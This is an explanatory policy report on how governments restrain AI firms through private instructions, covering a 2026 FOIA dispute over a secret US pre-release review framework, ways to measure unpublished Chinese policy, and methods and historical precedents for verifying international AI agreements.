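On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked ONCD, OSTP, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control office for the framework's text, the participating companies and the legal authority. It filed the requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the law used to obtain the FDIC's letters on cryptocurrency. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) also asked the agencies for a Vaughn index, which lists and justifies anything they withhold.

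ONCD answered on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, asking the court to order the records released by the end of the month. It argued that new models were going through a review whose rules nobody could examine in time to matter. A law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats was also due to expire on 30 September. The administration relied on that law for GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse it had announced in July to coordinate with AI companies on software flaws.

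OSTP quickly produced a first release of 132 pages, which Protect Democracy shared with the AI researcher Gary Marcus. Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had greyed out nearly all of the release. The pages mainly confirmed that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

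The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government declined to release the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a 30 October letter, ONCD said on behalf of all four agencies that every page they had found was exempt from disclosure. The court had not ruled on that claim by 6 November, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

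### What the list of withheld records shows

The index lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a site that covers AI lawsuits.

| Record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; cybersecurity information-sharing law; internal deliberation and legal advice |
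| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI labs naming trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; cybersecurity information-sharing law; confidential business information |

The index confirms that a framework exists as a seven-page document dated one day before the deadline. These details had rested on unnamed sources. The date supports the White House's claim that it finished on time, though officials could have revised the text after the August meeting.

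The 28 messages all went from the government to AI labs, and each named trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government said it withheld the messages because the partners came from confidential customer lists submitted to ONCD. This suggests that a lab sends in a list of customers and officials reply with the ones they have cleared. If so, OpenAI's statement that it had "shared" its GPT-5.6 partners with the government and Axios's report that the government had approved them could both be accurate.

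The first message is from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release and five weeks before the framework's date, so officials were clearing customers before they had finished writing the rules. Clearance continued after the emergency in June, as the last message is from 17 September, ten weeks after GPT-5.6 became generally available. The messages may well have continued after that date, because the agencies were searching their files around then and would not have found later ones.

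The 28 messages, each less than two pages long, averaged one every three days over those twelve weeks. The index does not name the labs or the models, so the messages could represent many small additions to one lab's list or several releases by different labs.

The index also contains a clue to the legal basis. Protect Democracy had asked for records identifying the authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, and the government pointed only to the draft order. It said the draft included discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The draft is dated three days after Trump rejected the stricter version, so officials had evidently discussed their legal powers while rewriting the order. There may be no separate legal opinion on the framework, or the search may have missed one.

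The government's strongest ground for secrecy is the national security exemption, which protects properly classified information. It is also the ground that fits worst with the government's earlier statements, because a White House official implied in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it afterwards, or the official may have been imprecise. The exemption will be harder to defend in court if officials showed the same text to company staff without security clearances.

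### A licence in practice?

Critics on the left and the right have called the result a licensing system. An October 2026 analysis on Lawfare, a law and national security website, used the phrase "De Facto AI Model Licensing System" in its title, and the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, takes a similar view. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", which he expected to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach.

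The administration says that companies choose to take part and that the review is a necessary precaution. Axios' source said that officials wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards for models this powerful. That concern is reasonable, and the argument for some kind of review holds whether or not the review is voluntary. Anthropic itself said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, though under a transparent process set by statute.

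Altman's view falls between these. He has treated the process as a productive first attempt, but told staff in June that limited release was "not our preferred long term model".

The disagreement is largely about what happens to a lab that refuses. A licensing system needs a penalty for going ahead without permission, and the executive order contains none. The best evidence that a penalty exists anyway comes from June, when Anthropic reportedly declined a request, received an order backed by criminal penalties, and regained its models after making promises. OpenAI then accepted limits it had not expected. A company watching those three weeks would reasonably conclude that the framework was voluntary more on paper than in practice, whether or not a court would consider the pressure coercion.

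The case is weaker for the period since August. No lab is publicly known to have refused the review, so nobody outside government can tell whether officials would punish one that did. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, and it may have been willing to do so without pressure. The licensing label also fits only part of the industry, because developers of open-weight models need no clearance.

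A bill by Senator Mark Warner would replace the voluntary scheme with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to Faegre Drinker. The benchmark might well remain classified, but a lab that objected would have a published law to challenge.

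## How outside analysts can read a policy that is not written down

Researchers usually measure national AI policy by counting the laws a country has passed, the strategies it has announced or the measures in a database, and comparing the totals across countries or years. Anyone can check these totals, but they leave out private instructions, so a government that relies on such instructions can seem to have hardly any policy.

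The total also depends on what the researcher includes. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) lists ten notable Chinese documents on governing AI. It covers only national documents that mainly target AI or algorithms, so it leaves out China's 2021 personal data law, local rules on self-driving vehicles and plans to stimulate the industry. A broader definition would have made the list longer without any change in Chinese policy.

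Most counts also cover only what governments publish. *What China's dozens of 'five-year plans' say about climate and energy* (Patel and Liu, 2026) found that almost three quarters of the 72 five-year plans China had published that year included climate or energy policies. A similar count of technology plans in the previous five-year round would have missed an important one, the Ministry of Science and Technology's plan for science and innovation. The ministry kept it secret, according to *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China*, a study by the German research institute MERICS. Outsiders know the plan exists because local governments have mentioned it in their own documents since 2021.

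Policy trackers also miss unwritten instructions. Digital Policy Alert, which follows digital regulation around the world, logs each policy as a series of dated events. For China's 2026 rules on humanlike AI, it lists adoption on 10 April and entry into force on 15 July, and cites the official text. A regulator's phone call to a company has no adoption date and no text to cite. The OECD's database of national AI policies relies largely on government submissions, and officials who chose to give an instruction privately have little reason to report it.

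### Measuring industrial policy from text

Another weakness of counting is that governments use the same tool for different purposes. Brazil raised tariffs on IT goods to strengthen its IT sector, while Pakistan added a 1% duty on most imports to raise revenue. *Measuring Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and colleagues, 2025) aims to count only measures like Brazil's. It defines industrial policy as deliberate government action to change the composition of the domestic economy for a public goal.

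They worked from the Global Trade Alert, a database of measures that change how foreign businesses fare against domestic ones. Its staff search ministry websites and official gazettes, trace press reports back to official documents and write a short English summary of each measure. The summaries often mention the government's aim, so Juhász and colleagues used them to sort the measures in four steps:

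1. Research assistants read 2,932 summaries, about 6% of the total, and labelled each one "industrial policy", "not industrial policy" or "not enough information". The majority decided, and Juhász settled 101 ties.
2. The team checked how often the assistants agreed, using two standard scores on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The results were between 0.6 and 0.8.
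3. They trained BERT, an early language model, on 65% of the labelled summaries, used 20% to adjust its settings and kept 15% for a final test. For comparison, they trained a simpler model that looks only at how often words and word pairs appear.
4. BERT performed better, so they used it to label all 47,283 national measures and then counted industrial policies by country, sector and year.

A further check used the sanctions that governments imposed on Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Sanctions restrict trade but are not meant to develop an industry, and the model classified nearly all of them as not being industrial policy.

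Among measures with an identifiable goal, 44% to 63% were industrial policy. Governments used subsidies and export support far more than tariffs, and rich countries accounted for most of the activity. In a revised version of the paper, Juhász, Lane and Perez (2025) report that industrial policy tends to support sectors where a country is already strong, a pattern missed by the older method of using tariffs as a proxy.

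### What a text-based measure must miss

The method can capture guidance without legal force as long as a government publishes it. One entry is a Chinese ministry's published guidance on maintaining the country's position in shipbuilding. The private advice against Nvidia's H20 chips would also fit the definition, because it steered buyers towards Chinese chipmakers, but there is no official statement to summarise. The database's staff rarely rely on press reports alone.

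Juhász and colleagues take the wording of a policy at face value and do not test whether it binds anyone or hides another motive. They argue that governments often have good reason to be open about industrial policy, since it usually needs private companies to take part. This is a fair defence for subsidies, which companies have to hear about before they can apply, but not for private instructions, which officials can give directly to the few companies concerned.

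Published texts are often uninformative too. The assistants could identify a goal in only 36% of the summaries they read. Local policy is mostly missing from the database, and the team left out its 1,371 subnational measures because coverage was so patchy. In related work on semiconductors, the team found that Chinese provincial policies were typically missing.

Juhász and colleagues also acknowledge that the database may cover large countries and transparent governments better than others. Part of the lead that rich countries have in industrial policy could therefore come from better record-keeping. They compared the database with a narrower one from the OECD and found broadly similar coverage where the two overlap. This is reassuring about published measures, but both datasets depend on official records and will miss what officials never recorded.

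### How much the absence of a rule proves

How much an analyst can infer from finding no published rule depends on how often that kind of government publishes its rules. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 states restrain their AI firms. An analyst who knows nothing else about a state should think there is a 30% chance that it restrains its firms. Suppose also that 5% of the states that do not restrain their firms publish a rule anyway, perhaps for show.

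| | If restraining states publish 90% of the time | If they publish 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Restraining states with no published rule | 30 of 300 | 180 of 300 |
| Other states with no published rule | 665 of 700 | 665 of 700 |
| Chance that a state with no published rule restrains its firms | 30 ÷ 695 = 4% | 180 ÷ 845 = 21% |

If states that restrain their AI firms nearly always publish their rules, finding no published rule almost rules out restraint. If they often use private instructions instead, the same finding only lowers the estimated probability of restraint from 30% to 21%. In the extreme case, where they publish no more often than other states, the estimate stays at 30%.

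Analysts can use a government's past habits as one guide to its unwritten policy. In May 2026 Trivium China noted that, according to official media, the Communist Party's main commission for economic reform had not met since August 2024, in contrast with the previous decade. The firm concluded that the commission appeared to have been sidelined. That is a reasonable reading if official media reliably report the commission's meetings, but the gap would be much weaker evidence if they had stopped reporting them.

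### Counting what China does not publish

Analysts can also look at what share of its documents a government publishes. China's State Council, or cabinet, numbers many of its documents in sequence. If a researcher can find numbers 1 to 5 and 7 to 10, number 6 presumably exists but is not public.

The researcher also needs to know how many documents came after the last public one. Statisticians solved a similar problem in the Second World War, when they used serial numbers on captured German tanks to estimate how many Germany had built. If k is the number of items found and m is the highest number among them, the estimated total is

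m + m/k − 1

Suppose an office has published 8 documents in a year, and the highest serial number among them is 20. The estimated total is 20 + 20/8 − 1 = 21.5 documents, so the office has published about 37% of them. The formula assumes that officials are equally likely to withhold a document from any point in the sequence. The estimate would be too low if they withheld everything from the last months of the year.

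In *Missing Cases in China's Courts*, Wu and Yang tested the method on court judgments, which Chinese courts also number. They compared the estimates with actual totals from court work reports and from internal statistics for Henan province, using 110 data points. The median error was 4.1% for criminal cases and 9.5% for civil and administrative ones. The estimates are accurate enough to show large changes in what courts publish.

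MERICS found that the published share of top-level State Council documents fell from 88% in 2015 to 68% in 2022. If the states that restrain their firms in the imaginary example published their rules at these rates, the chance that a state with no published rule was restraining its firms would be 5% using the 2015 rate and 13% using the 2022 rate. Technology policy may well be more secretive than average, because disclosure of documents on science and innovation began to decline after 2017. China's disclosure rules also don't apply to Party bodies, and MERICS counts the CAC, the main AI regulator, as a Party body.

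China's national legislature has become more secretive too. NPC Observer's *The Chinese Legislature's Hidden Agenda* (2022) reported that it withheld five draft laws from the public in 2020 and 2021, as many as in the previous five years. Ten drafts are too few to establish a trend by themselves, but the increase fits the other evidence.

Other figures suggest more openness. In a Chinese Academy of Social Sciences assessment reported by China Daily, 31 State Council departments, about 65% of those evaluated, had published draft documents with explanations. All the bodies evaluated had a website section for official documents. The academy measured whether departments publish, and MERICS measured how much is missing, so both could be right. Courts have also uploaded more judgments since 2024, after a sharp fall from 2021, according to Wu and Yang.

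Analysts should save copies of the documents they rely on, because some disappear after publication. MERICS tested links to policy documents and found that 22% had stopped working within two years. Most had broken because of website problems or redesigns, but officials had deliberately removed about 2%.

All these figures cover only formal, numbered documents, so they miss instructions given by telephone. A government could publish every numbered document and still tell AI firms what to do in private. The published share is therefore only indirect evidence of how open officials are about AI, although it is probably the best measure an outsider can calculate.

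### Do China's published rules matter?

According to Sheehan, some Western analysts dismiss published Chinese AI rules as "meaningless pieces of paper" on the grounds that President Xi and the Communist Party have unchecked power to disregard them. If they are right, a published rule would be weak evidence of restraint. In the imaginary example, suppose 40% of restraining states publish a rule and 5% of the other states publish one for show. Then 120 of the 155 states with a published rule, or 77%, restrain their firms. If 20% of the other states published for show, the figure would fall to 120 of 260, or 46%.

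Sheehan accepts that this view is partly true of Chinese politics but argues that it overlooks what the rules require. Developers of certain algorithms must enter them in a government registry, disclose how they trained them and on what data, and complete a security self-assessment. Sheehan expected these requirements to change how Chinese companies build AI and to spread abroad with their products. He also thought officials were gaining regulatory experience with each rule.

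The two sides are partly talking about different people. Xi's power to ignore a rule does not extend to ByteDance, and a company cannot know in advance which rules the leadership will drop. The dismissive view is strongest where a rule limits the state or forbids something the leadership wants. It is weaker for duties that fall on private companies and that the government loses nothing by enforcing.

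*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) found that the earlier rules had a mixed record. They led platforms to let users switch off algorithmic recommendations, but many provisions, such as the duty to "actively transmit positive energy", were too vague to enforce. An April 2023 draft on generative AI required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, which was effectively impossible. Chinese scholars published objections, large companies including Baidu quietly lobbied, and the final version that July was softer.

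The lobbying is good evidence that companies took the rule seriously, because they would have had little reason to fight a rule they could ignore. The episode also shows that a published draft can mislead, since an analyst who read only the April version would have thought China was about to make chatbots almost illegal.

### The companion rules of July 2026

A stronger test came when China regulated AI that imitates people. On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies published binding rules that take effect on 15 July, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The rules apply to services that offer "sustained emotional interaction". Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reported that providers must detect emotional distress, step in during a crisis and remind users who have been chatting for more than two hours.

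Less than two weeks before the deadline, the companies behind two of China's most popular chatbots announced that they would withdraw features that let users create AI characters. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported that ByteDance would close Doubao's feature on 15 July. Alibaba set 10 July for Qwen's humanlike characters and 15 July for the rest. Tencent had already removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao assistant in June, according to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

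The withdrawals upset some users, who were losing characters they had talked to for a long time. The companies also went further than the rules required. The rules exempt tutors and workplace assistants that do not offer sustained emotional interaction, but users had created tutors as well as companions with the withdrawn features. Removing everything was presumably cheaper than working out which characters counted as companions and monitoring their users for distress.

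Doubao's notice to users blamed "product function adjustments" and did not mention the rules. An analyst who relied on that explanation would have missed the connection to the rules, although the date made it fairly obvious. In *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), technology commentator Liu Dingding says the companies might also have wanted to spend less on features with limited commercial value. That could explain why they closed the features instead of adapting them, but not why two rivals chose the same day.

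ByteDance has not left the market. Its notice directed users to a separate companion app, according to a Bloomberg story, *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026). The company may have wanted to keep the new duties away from its main product. The published text changed what large companies offered before officials had punished anyone under it, though it may not have been the only cause, because officials may also have spoken to the companies privately. The companies probably lost little by dropping the features, so the episode is weaker evidence of how a company would respond to a rule that stopped it from training its best model.

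Translation can also mislead, as it did in this story. Xinhua wrote that the platforms had suspended their "AI agent features", which an English reader could take to mean software that carries out tasks by itself. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) explained that the features were characters for role-playing, language practice and similar uses, not agents that shop or make bookings. Counting this as a Chinese restriction on AI agents would have been wrong.

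### Checking a reported instruction

When the only trace of a policy is a news report, an analyst can ask five questions about it:

- **Are the sources independent?** Two reports that rest on the same person count as one. Sources with different motives, such as a buyer and a seller, are worth more than several people at one company.
- **Does the report name an agency?** If it does, the analyst can check whether that agency has any power over the company, and can look for its name in later documents. A report that mentions only "regulators" is harder to disprove.
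- **Did companies do something costly?** A company that gives up sales or goes without equipment it needs is better evidence than one that drops an unprofitable feature. The analyst still has to ask whether it had another reason.
- **How did officials reply?** An official who confirms an instruction usually settles whether it exists. A denial is weak evidence, and so is silence unless officials have a duty to answer.
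- **Do later records fit?** Company accounts, licensing data and court filings can support or contradict a report, though they often take months to appear.

The January 2026 report that China would let companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips only when "necessary" shows how the answers can improve with time.

| Question | In January 2026 | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sources | One outlet, citing two people | Reuters and the *Financial Times* described similar limits, possibly from overlapping sources |
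| Named agency | Not clear from the summary | The state planning agency, which approved purchases |
| Costly behaviour | Too early to tell | About 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong despite strong demand on the mainland |
| Official reply | No confirmation | No response from the ministries |
| Later records | None yet | American data showing approved exports that had not shipped |

In January a cautious reader might have thought the report slightly more likely than not to be accurate. By November the evidence that Chinese officials were holding back imports was strong, even though no Chinese agency had confirmed it. The exact wording of the instruction is less certain, because the only sources for the word "necessary" are still the two people who described it in January. An analyst who needs to know what officials allowed, and not just that they restricted imports, would have to treat that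 part as unconfirmed.

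## Verifying AI restraint that rests on private instructions

The evidence that Chinese officials were holding back H200 imports took about ten months to become strong. A government that has slowed its own AI programme because a rival promised to do the same cannot comfortably wait that long, since the rival could train a new model in the meantime. But governments have tools that outside analysts lack, such as intelligence agencies and, if the rival consents, inspectors. Researchers have proposed many technical ways to check AI agreements, and almost none involve reading the other state's laws.

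### What the proposals measure

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how two governments could check where the AI chips are, whether known chips are training a very large model, and whether the model a developer submits for testing is the one it uses. Inspectors could start locating chips immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards and put less effort into searching for secret buildings, because the supply chain is narrow and it is increasingly possible to train one model across many scattered sites.

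Inspectors would check for large training runs mostly by accounting for chip use. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, and so 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days, and a forbidden training run would need 6 million. If inspectors confirm that permitted work used 17 million chip-hours, only 4.6 million remain, so the forbidden run did not happen there. A 5% error in measuring the total, about 1.1 million chip-hours, would not change that conclusion. At a site with 100,000 chips, however, a 5% error is 10.8 million chip-hours, so inspectors could miss the run even if the totals seem to match.

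Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that a state must show it has no undeclared data centres. They describe six "layers" of evidence. Three are technical: security features in chips that log what the chips do, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They argue that a full version of any layer could verify compliance on its own, so a state that cheated would have to defeat all six.

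Most of this technology does not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least mature. Among the methods for confirming a state's claims, only physical inspection is ready to use now. Meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Software can already recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but that figure comes from cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested the software against operators trying to disguise their work. The human layers need much less preparation.

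Methods such as power metering test what firms do. A data centre's meter gives the same reading whether a law, a phone call from an official or a lack of customers is keeping the load low. A partner state can therefore check a promise not to train models above a certain size even if the other state never publishes a rule.

Law matters more when inspectors need access. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whose cooperation they require. Five need none from the suspected state: satellite and infrared images, whistleblowers, energy data, customs records and financial intelligence. The rest depend on inspectors or special chips. A government that steers its firms only by request may have no power to make them admit foreign inspectors. Baker and colleagues assume that a government in an international AI agreement could constrain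 the companies on its territory, which would be doubtful under a voluntary scheme like the American one of June 2026.

### Promises that leave little trace in a data centre

Anyone can see when a company releases a model to the public. A limited release, such as OpenAI's initial release of GPT-5.6, is harder to detect unless the company announces it, and purely internal use is harder still. Baker and colleagues point out that testing public products would not reveal a model used privately for disinformation or hacking, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers and show them something tamer.

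Running a model for a few users also takes far fewer chips than training one. The six layers are designed for activities that use thousands of chips for months. Two of them, the chip features and the devices between chips, might also work for small deployments, but they are among the least ready. Scher and Thiergart suggest locking a model's parameters inside one data centre and watching that site closely. The partner would still have to trust that nobody had copied the parameters earlier.

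Promises about exports are hard to verify for a similar reason. A developer can export a model by sending a file, which doesn't go through customs, or keep the file and sell access over the internet. Counting chips would not detect either kind of export. Checking is easier for the partner if the buyer is in its own country or a friendly one. If China promised to stop selling access to its best models abroad, foreign governments could ask their own companies whether the service still worked. They would learn less about a promise to withhold models from one country, because users there could buy access through a reseller.

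Military promises are the hardest to check. A rule might limit frontier models specialised for military purposes, for instance by restricting training on weapons data, but Baker and colleagues note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications. A promise of human control is harder still to check because it concerns the people around the model, and the chips, software and electricity use are the same whether or not an officer approves each strike. Even truthful testimony might not show whether the promise was kept, since an officer who studies a target for an hour and one who has five seconds to press a button are both "involved".

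### The US-China talks of 2026

American and Chinese leaders reportedly made a promise of this type in November 2026, two months after making more modest ones. During Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both published the terms. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) carries the Chinese version, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two versions match closely, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and they differ slightly on whether the next exchange would happen "by" or "in" November.

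Because these are promises to talk, each side will know whether the other keeps them. Neither text defines an incident or requires anyone to report one. The militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

Comparing two governments' accounts of an agreement is an easy way to find out whether they think they made the same promise. Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that after an earlier summit in May 2026, the White House announced that China would buy more than $17 billion of American farm products a year, but China did not confirm this. Gabriel Wildau, an analyst at the advisory firm Teneo, thought the inconsistencies were minor, but a partner would want to know about them before relying on either account.

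The November promise offered much less to compare. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he did not describe any. China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the military agreement public on 20 November, when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how it would work.

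Bessent's wording left the scope unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him in the interview referring first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and finally saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first phrase would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the other two probably would not. China's public language about human control makes it likely that the leaders discussed the subject, but it is weak evidence that they agreed on a particular limit.

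The US and Chinese governments could have written something down, as they did in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons and both governments included this in their published accounts. That promise was no easier to check than restraint based on private instructions, but at least each side knew what the other had accepted.

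### Four combinations of rule and conduct

A partner that reads the other state's laws and watches its firms can make four kinds of mistake, depending on whether the restraint is real and whether a public rule describes it.

| | Firms are restrained | Firms are not restrained |
|---|---|---|
| **Public rule** | The partner sees a rule and quiet laboratories. It may dismiss the rule as show and keep racing. | The partner sees a rule and perhaps some enforcement. It may relax when it should not. |
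| **No public rule** | The partner sees quiet laboratories and no reason for the quiet. It may conclude that nothing is holding them back. | The partner sees no rule. It may mistake a shortage or a pause for restraint. |

Governments are most likely to miss a chance for mutual restraint when one of them restrains its labs without a public rule. A government may talk publicly about winning the AI race while privately telling its two leading labs to hold off on the next model, because it is worried about safety but does not want to look weak at home. Its partner hears the speeches, finds no rule and carries on. The first government then sees that nobody is reciprocating and has a strong reason to lift its instruction. As the example of the 1,000 imaginary states illustrated, the lack of a rule is weak evidence that a government is not restraining its labs if governments often prefer private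 instructions, but officials under pressure to keep up may treat it as proof.

Taking a public rule at face value is more dangerous for the partner. Officials may simply never enforce the rule, or they may contradict it in private guidance to firms. In a similar case in 1969, a Bank of England official told banks that lending could grow, although the published ceiling still stood. In AI, a ministry might ban training above a certain size, fine a few small companies for breaking the ban, and tell its favourite lab that the ban does not apply to work of national importance. The fines would make the ban look more genuine. A partner should therefore give little weight to enforcement against minor firms and look at what the strongest ones are doing.

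This happened with a full treaty when the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no formal inspection process, and went on developing them in secret. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the convention's own procedures failed to detect the programme, which defectors revealed.

If a state has neither a rule nor any restraint, its partner may mistake inactivity for restraint. A lab that trains no large models because it cannot get chips looks the same from outside as one obeying an instruction, until the chips arrive. The 2026 chip trade shows that even a government with good information can struggle to identify motives. Bessent attributed weak Chinese purchases of the H200 to a "paucity of orders" as China built up its own chip industry, which suggests that buyers had lost interest. But many of the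 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese import approval.

Measuring conduct catches all four mistakes when the promise concerns large training runs. For a limited release or a military decision, the partner has to judge mostly by the rule, or by the absence of one.

### Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991–92

Governments have relied on each other's restraint without a treaty before. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells, and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar pledges on 5 October, and in January 1992 Boris Yeltsin repeated and extended them for Russia. The pledges were public, but the governments carried them out through internal orders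 to their armed forces. Neither side had the right to inspect the other's weapons, and they did not exchange lists of them.

The most visible parts were finished quickly. By May 1992 Moscow had brought the Soviet tactical weapons back to Russia from the other former Soviet republics, and in July Bush announced that the American withdrawals were complete. Outsiders had good reason to believe the Soviet weapons had been moved because other governments were watching them leave. In March Ukraine had even halted the transfers for several weeks, complaining that it had no assurance that Russia would dismantle the warheads.

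Once the warheads were inside Russia, no such witnesses remained. American aid paid for containers and safer rail cars to move the warheads, but Russia did not let Americans watch them being dismantled. In 2004 an American official said there was considerable concern that Russia had not fully kept its commitments. Russia replied that they were goodwill gestures, not obligations. By 2020 the State Department had formally judged that Russia was not adhering to all of them. The United States finished dismantling its own nuclear artillery shells in the early 2000s, and Americans could follow that work through official announcements and Congress.

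The initiatives were still worthwhile because they removed thousands of weapons from ships and forward bases within months, when a treaty would have taken years to negotiate. They worked best for movements that others could see and worst for activity in closed facilities. The division is roughly the same for AI, where outsiders can count chips more easily than they can learn what the people using them decided.

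### China's export assurances in the 1990s

China's promises about missile and nuclear exports are a closer parallel to AI restraint, because they concerned sales by companies. In November 1991 Chinese officials told the US secretary of state, James Baker, that China would observe the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among exporting countries to limit missile sales. A letter followed in February 1992, and the United States lifted its sanctions on two Chinese companies. In August 1993 the United States imposed new sanctions after concluding that China had sent missile equipment to Pakistan. The two governments disagreed partly over what China had promised, so a joint statement in October 1994 specified the range and payload of the missiles China would not sell.

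A subsidiary of China's state nuclear company sold about 5,000 ring magnets, a part for uranium-enrichment centrifuges, to a Pakistani weapons laboratory in 1994 and 1995. American intelligence found out, and the press reported the sale in early 1996. The United States decided against sanctions after Chinese officials said senior leaders had not known about it, and in May 1996 China publicly pledged not to assist nuclear facilities outside international safeguards.

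The most private assurance may have the best record. In October 1997 China promised the United States in a confidential letter that it would end its nuclear cooperation with Iran, apart from two small projects already under way. Within months American intelligence learned that the same subsidiary was discussing selling Iran hundreds of tonnes of a chemical used to process uranium. The United States complained, and China stopped the deal. China also dropped its plan to build a uranium conversion plant in Iran, although Iran later built the plant itself using Chinese designs.

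In each case the partner learned of the problem through its own intelligence, not from China. It could also ask for a correction, because both sides knew what the letter covered. China later turned much of this into law, publishing nuclear export rules in 1997 and missile rules in 2002. American officials kept sanctioning Chinese companies after that, so publication did not end the violations, but it did mean that Chinese companies could not claim to be unaware of the rules.

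### Private restraint can end overnight

Officials can withdraw a private request as easily as they made it, and they need not tell the partner. The firm may have kept its staff, data and code ready to restart.

Suppose a forbidden training run takes 100 days and inspectors visit every 90. If officials lift the instruction the day after a visit and the run starts immediately, the next inspection will come 89 days into the run, with 11 days to go. Inspectors who visited monthly would catch the run after 29 days at most, while the inspecting state still had time to object or catch up. Continuous monitoring would be better, if the inspected state allowed it.

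Treaties normally guard against this by requiring notice. When the United States decided in December 2001 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, it had to wait six months. But a government can ignore a notice clause. In August 2022 Russia stopped inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, and in February 2023 it announced that it was suspending its participation. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits anyway, so for a while their restraint rested on assurances instead of inspections. Wasil and colleagues note that this made compliance harder to confirm. The suspension was at least public, so the United States knew from then on what it could no longer check.

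### Who broke the promise?

If a partner finds that a lab has trained a model above the agreed size, the lab's own state may have told it to do so, or the lab may have defied that state. The right response depends on which happened, because a state that has lost control of a firm may welcome help in catching it.

Under Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001), a private person's conduct counts as the state's if the person was acting "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" that state. Funding alone is not enough. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Nicaraguan rebels known as the contras, but did not hold it responsible for all their acts because nobody had proved that it had effective control of the operations concerned. This standard is stricter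 than the one the 1988 trade panel applied to Japan's chip exports.

Under the Commission's commentary, a state that gives a firm lawful instructions does not generally bear the risk that the firm will carry them out unlawfully. But if the firm was acting under the state's effective control, the state is responsible for its conduct even if the firm ignored a particular instruction.

Private instructions make the test hard to apply because officials have withheld the evidence it requires. A government can say it told the lab to stop, and the partner cannot read the instruction to check. The government can also tell the lab to go ahead and later blame the lab. After the ring-magnet sale, the United States accepted that China's leaders had not known about it. That may have been true, but it also suited both governments, which wanted to avoid a rupture over trade.

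Careful wording can avoid much of this. A state that promises only not to train a certain kind of model may not be responsible if a private lab trains one, but a state that promises nobody on its territory will do so is responsible for any breach, whoever ordered it. The broader promise is much harder to keep through private requests, because it covers firms that officials have never contacted.

### When a state cannot prove that it complied

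Even an honest government can have trouble proving that it restrained its firms. If it gave the instructions by telephone, it has no document to show. If it wrote to them, it can produce the letter, but the partner will wonder when officials wrote it and whether they also sent one with the opposite instructions, which no document can rule out.

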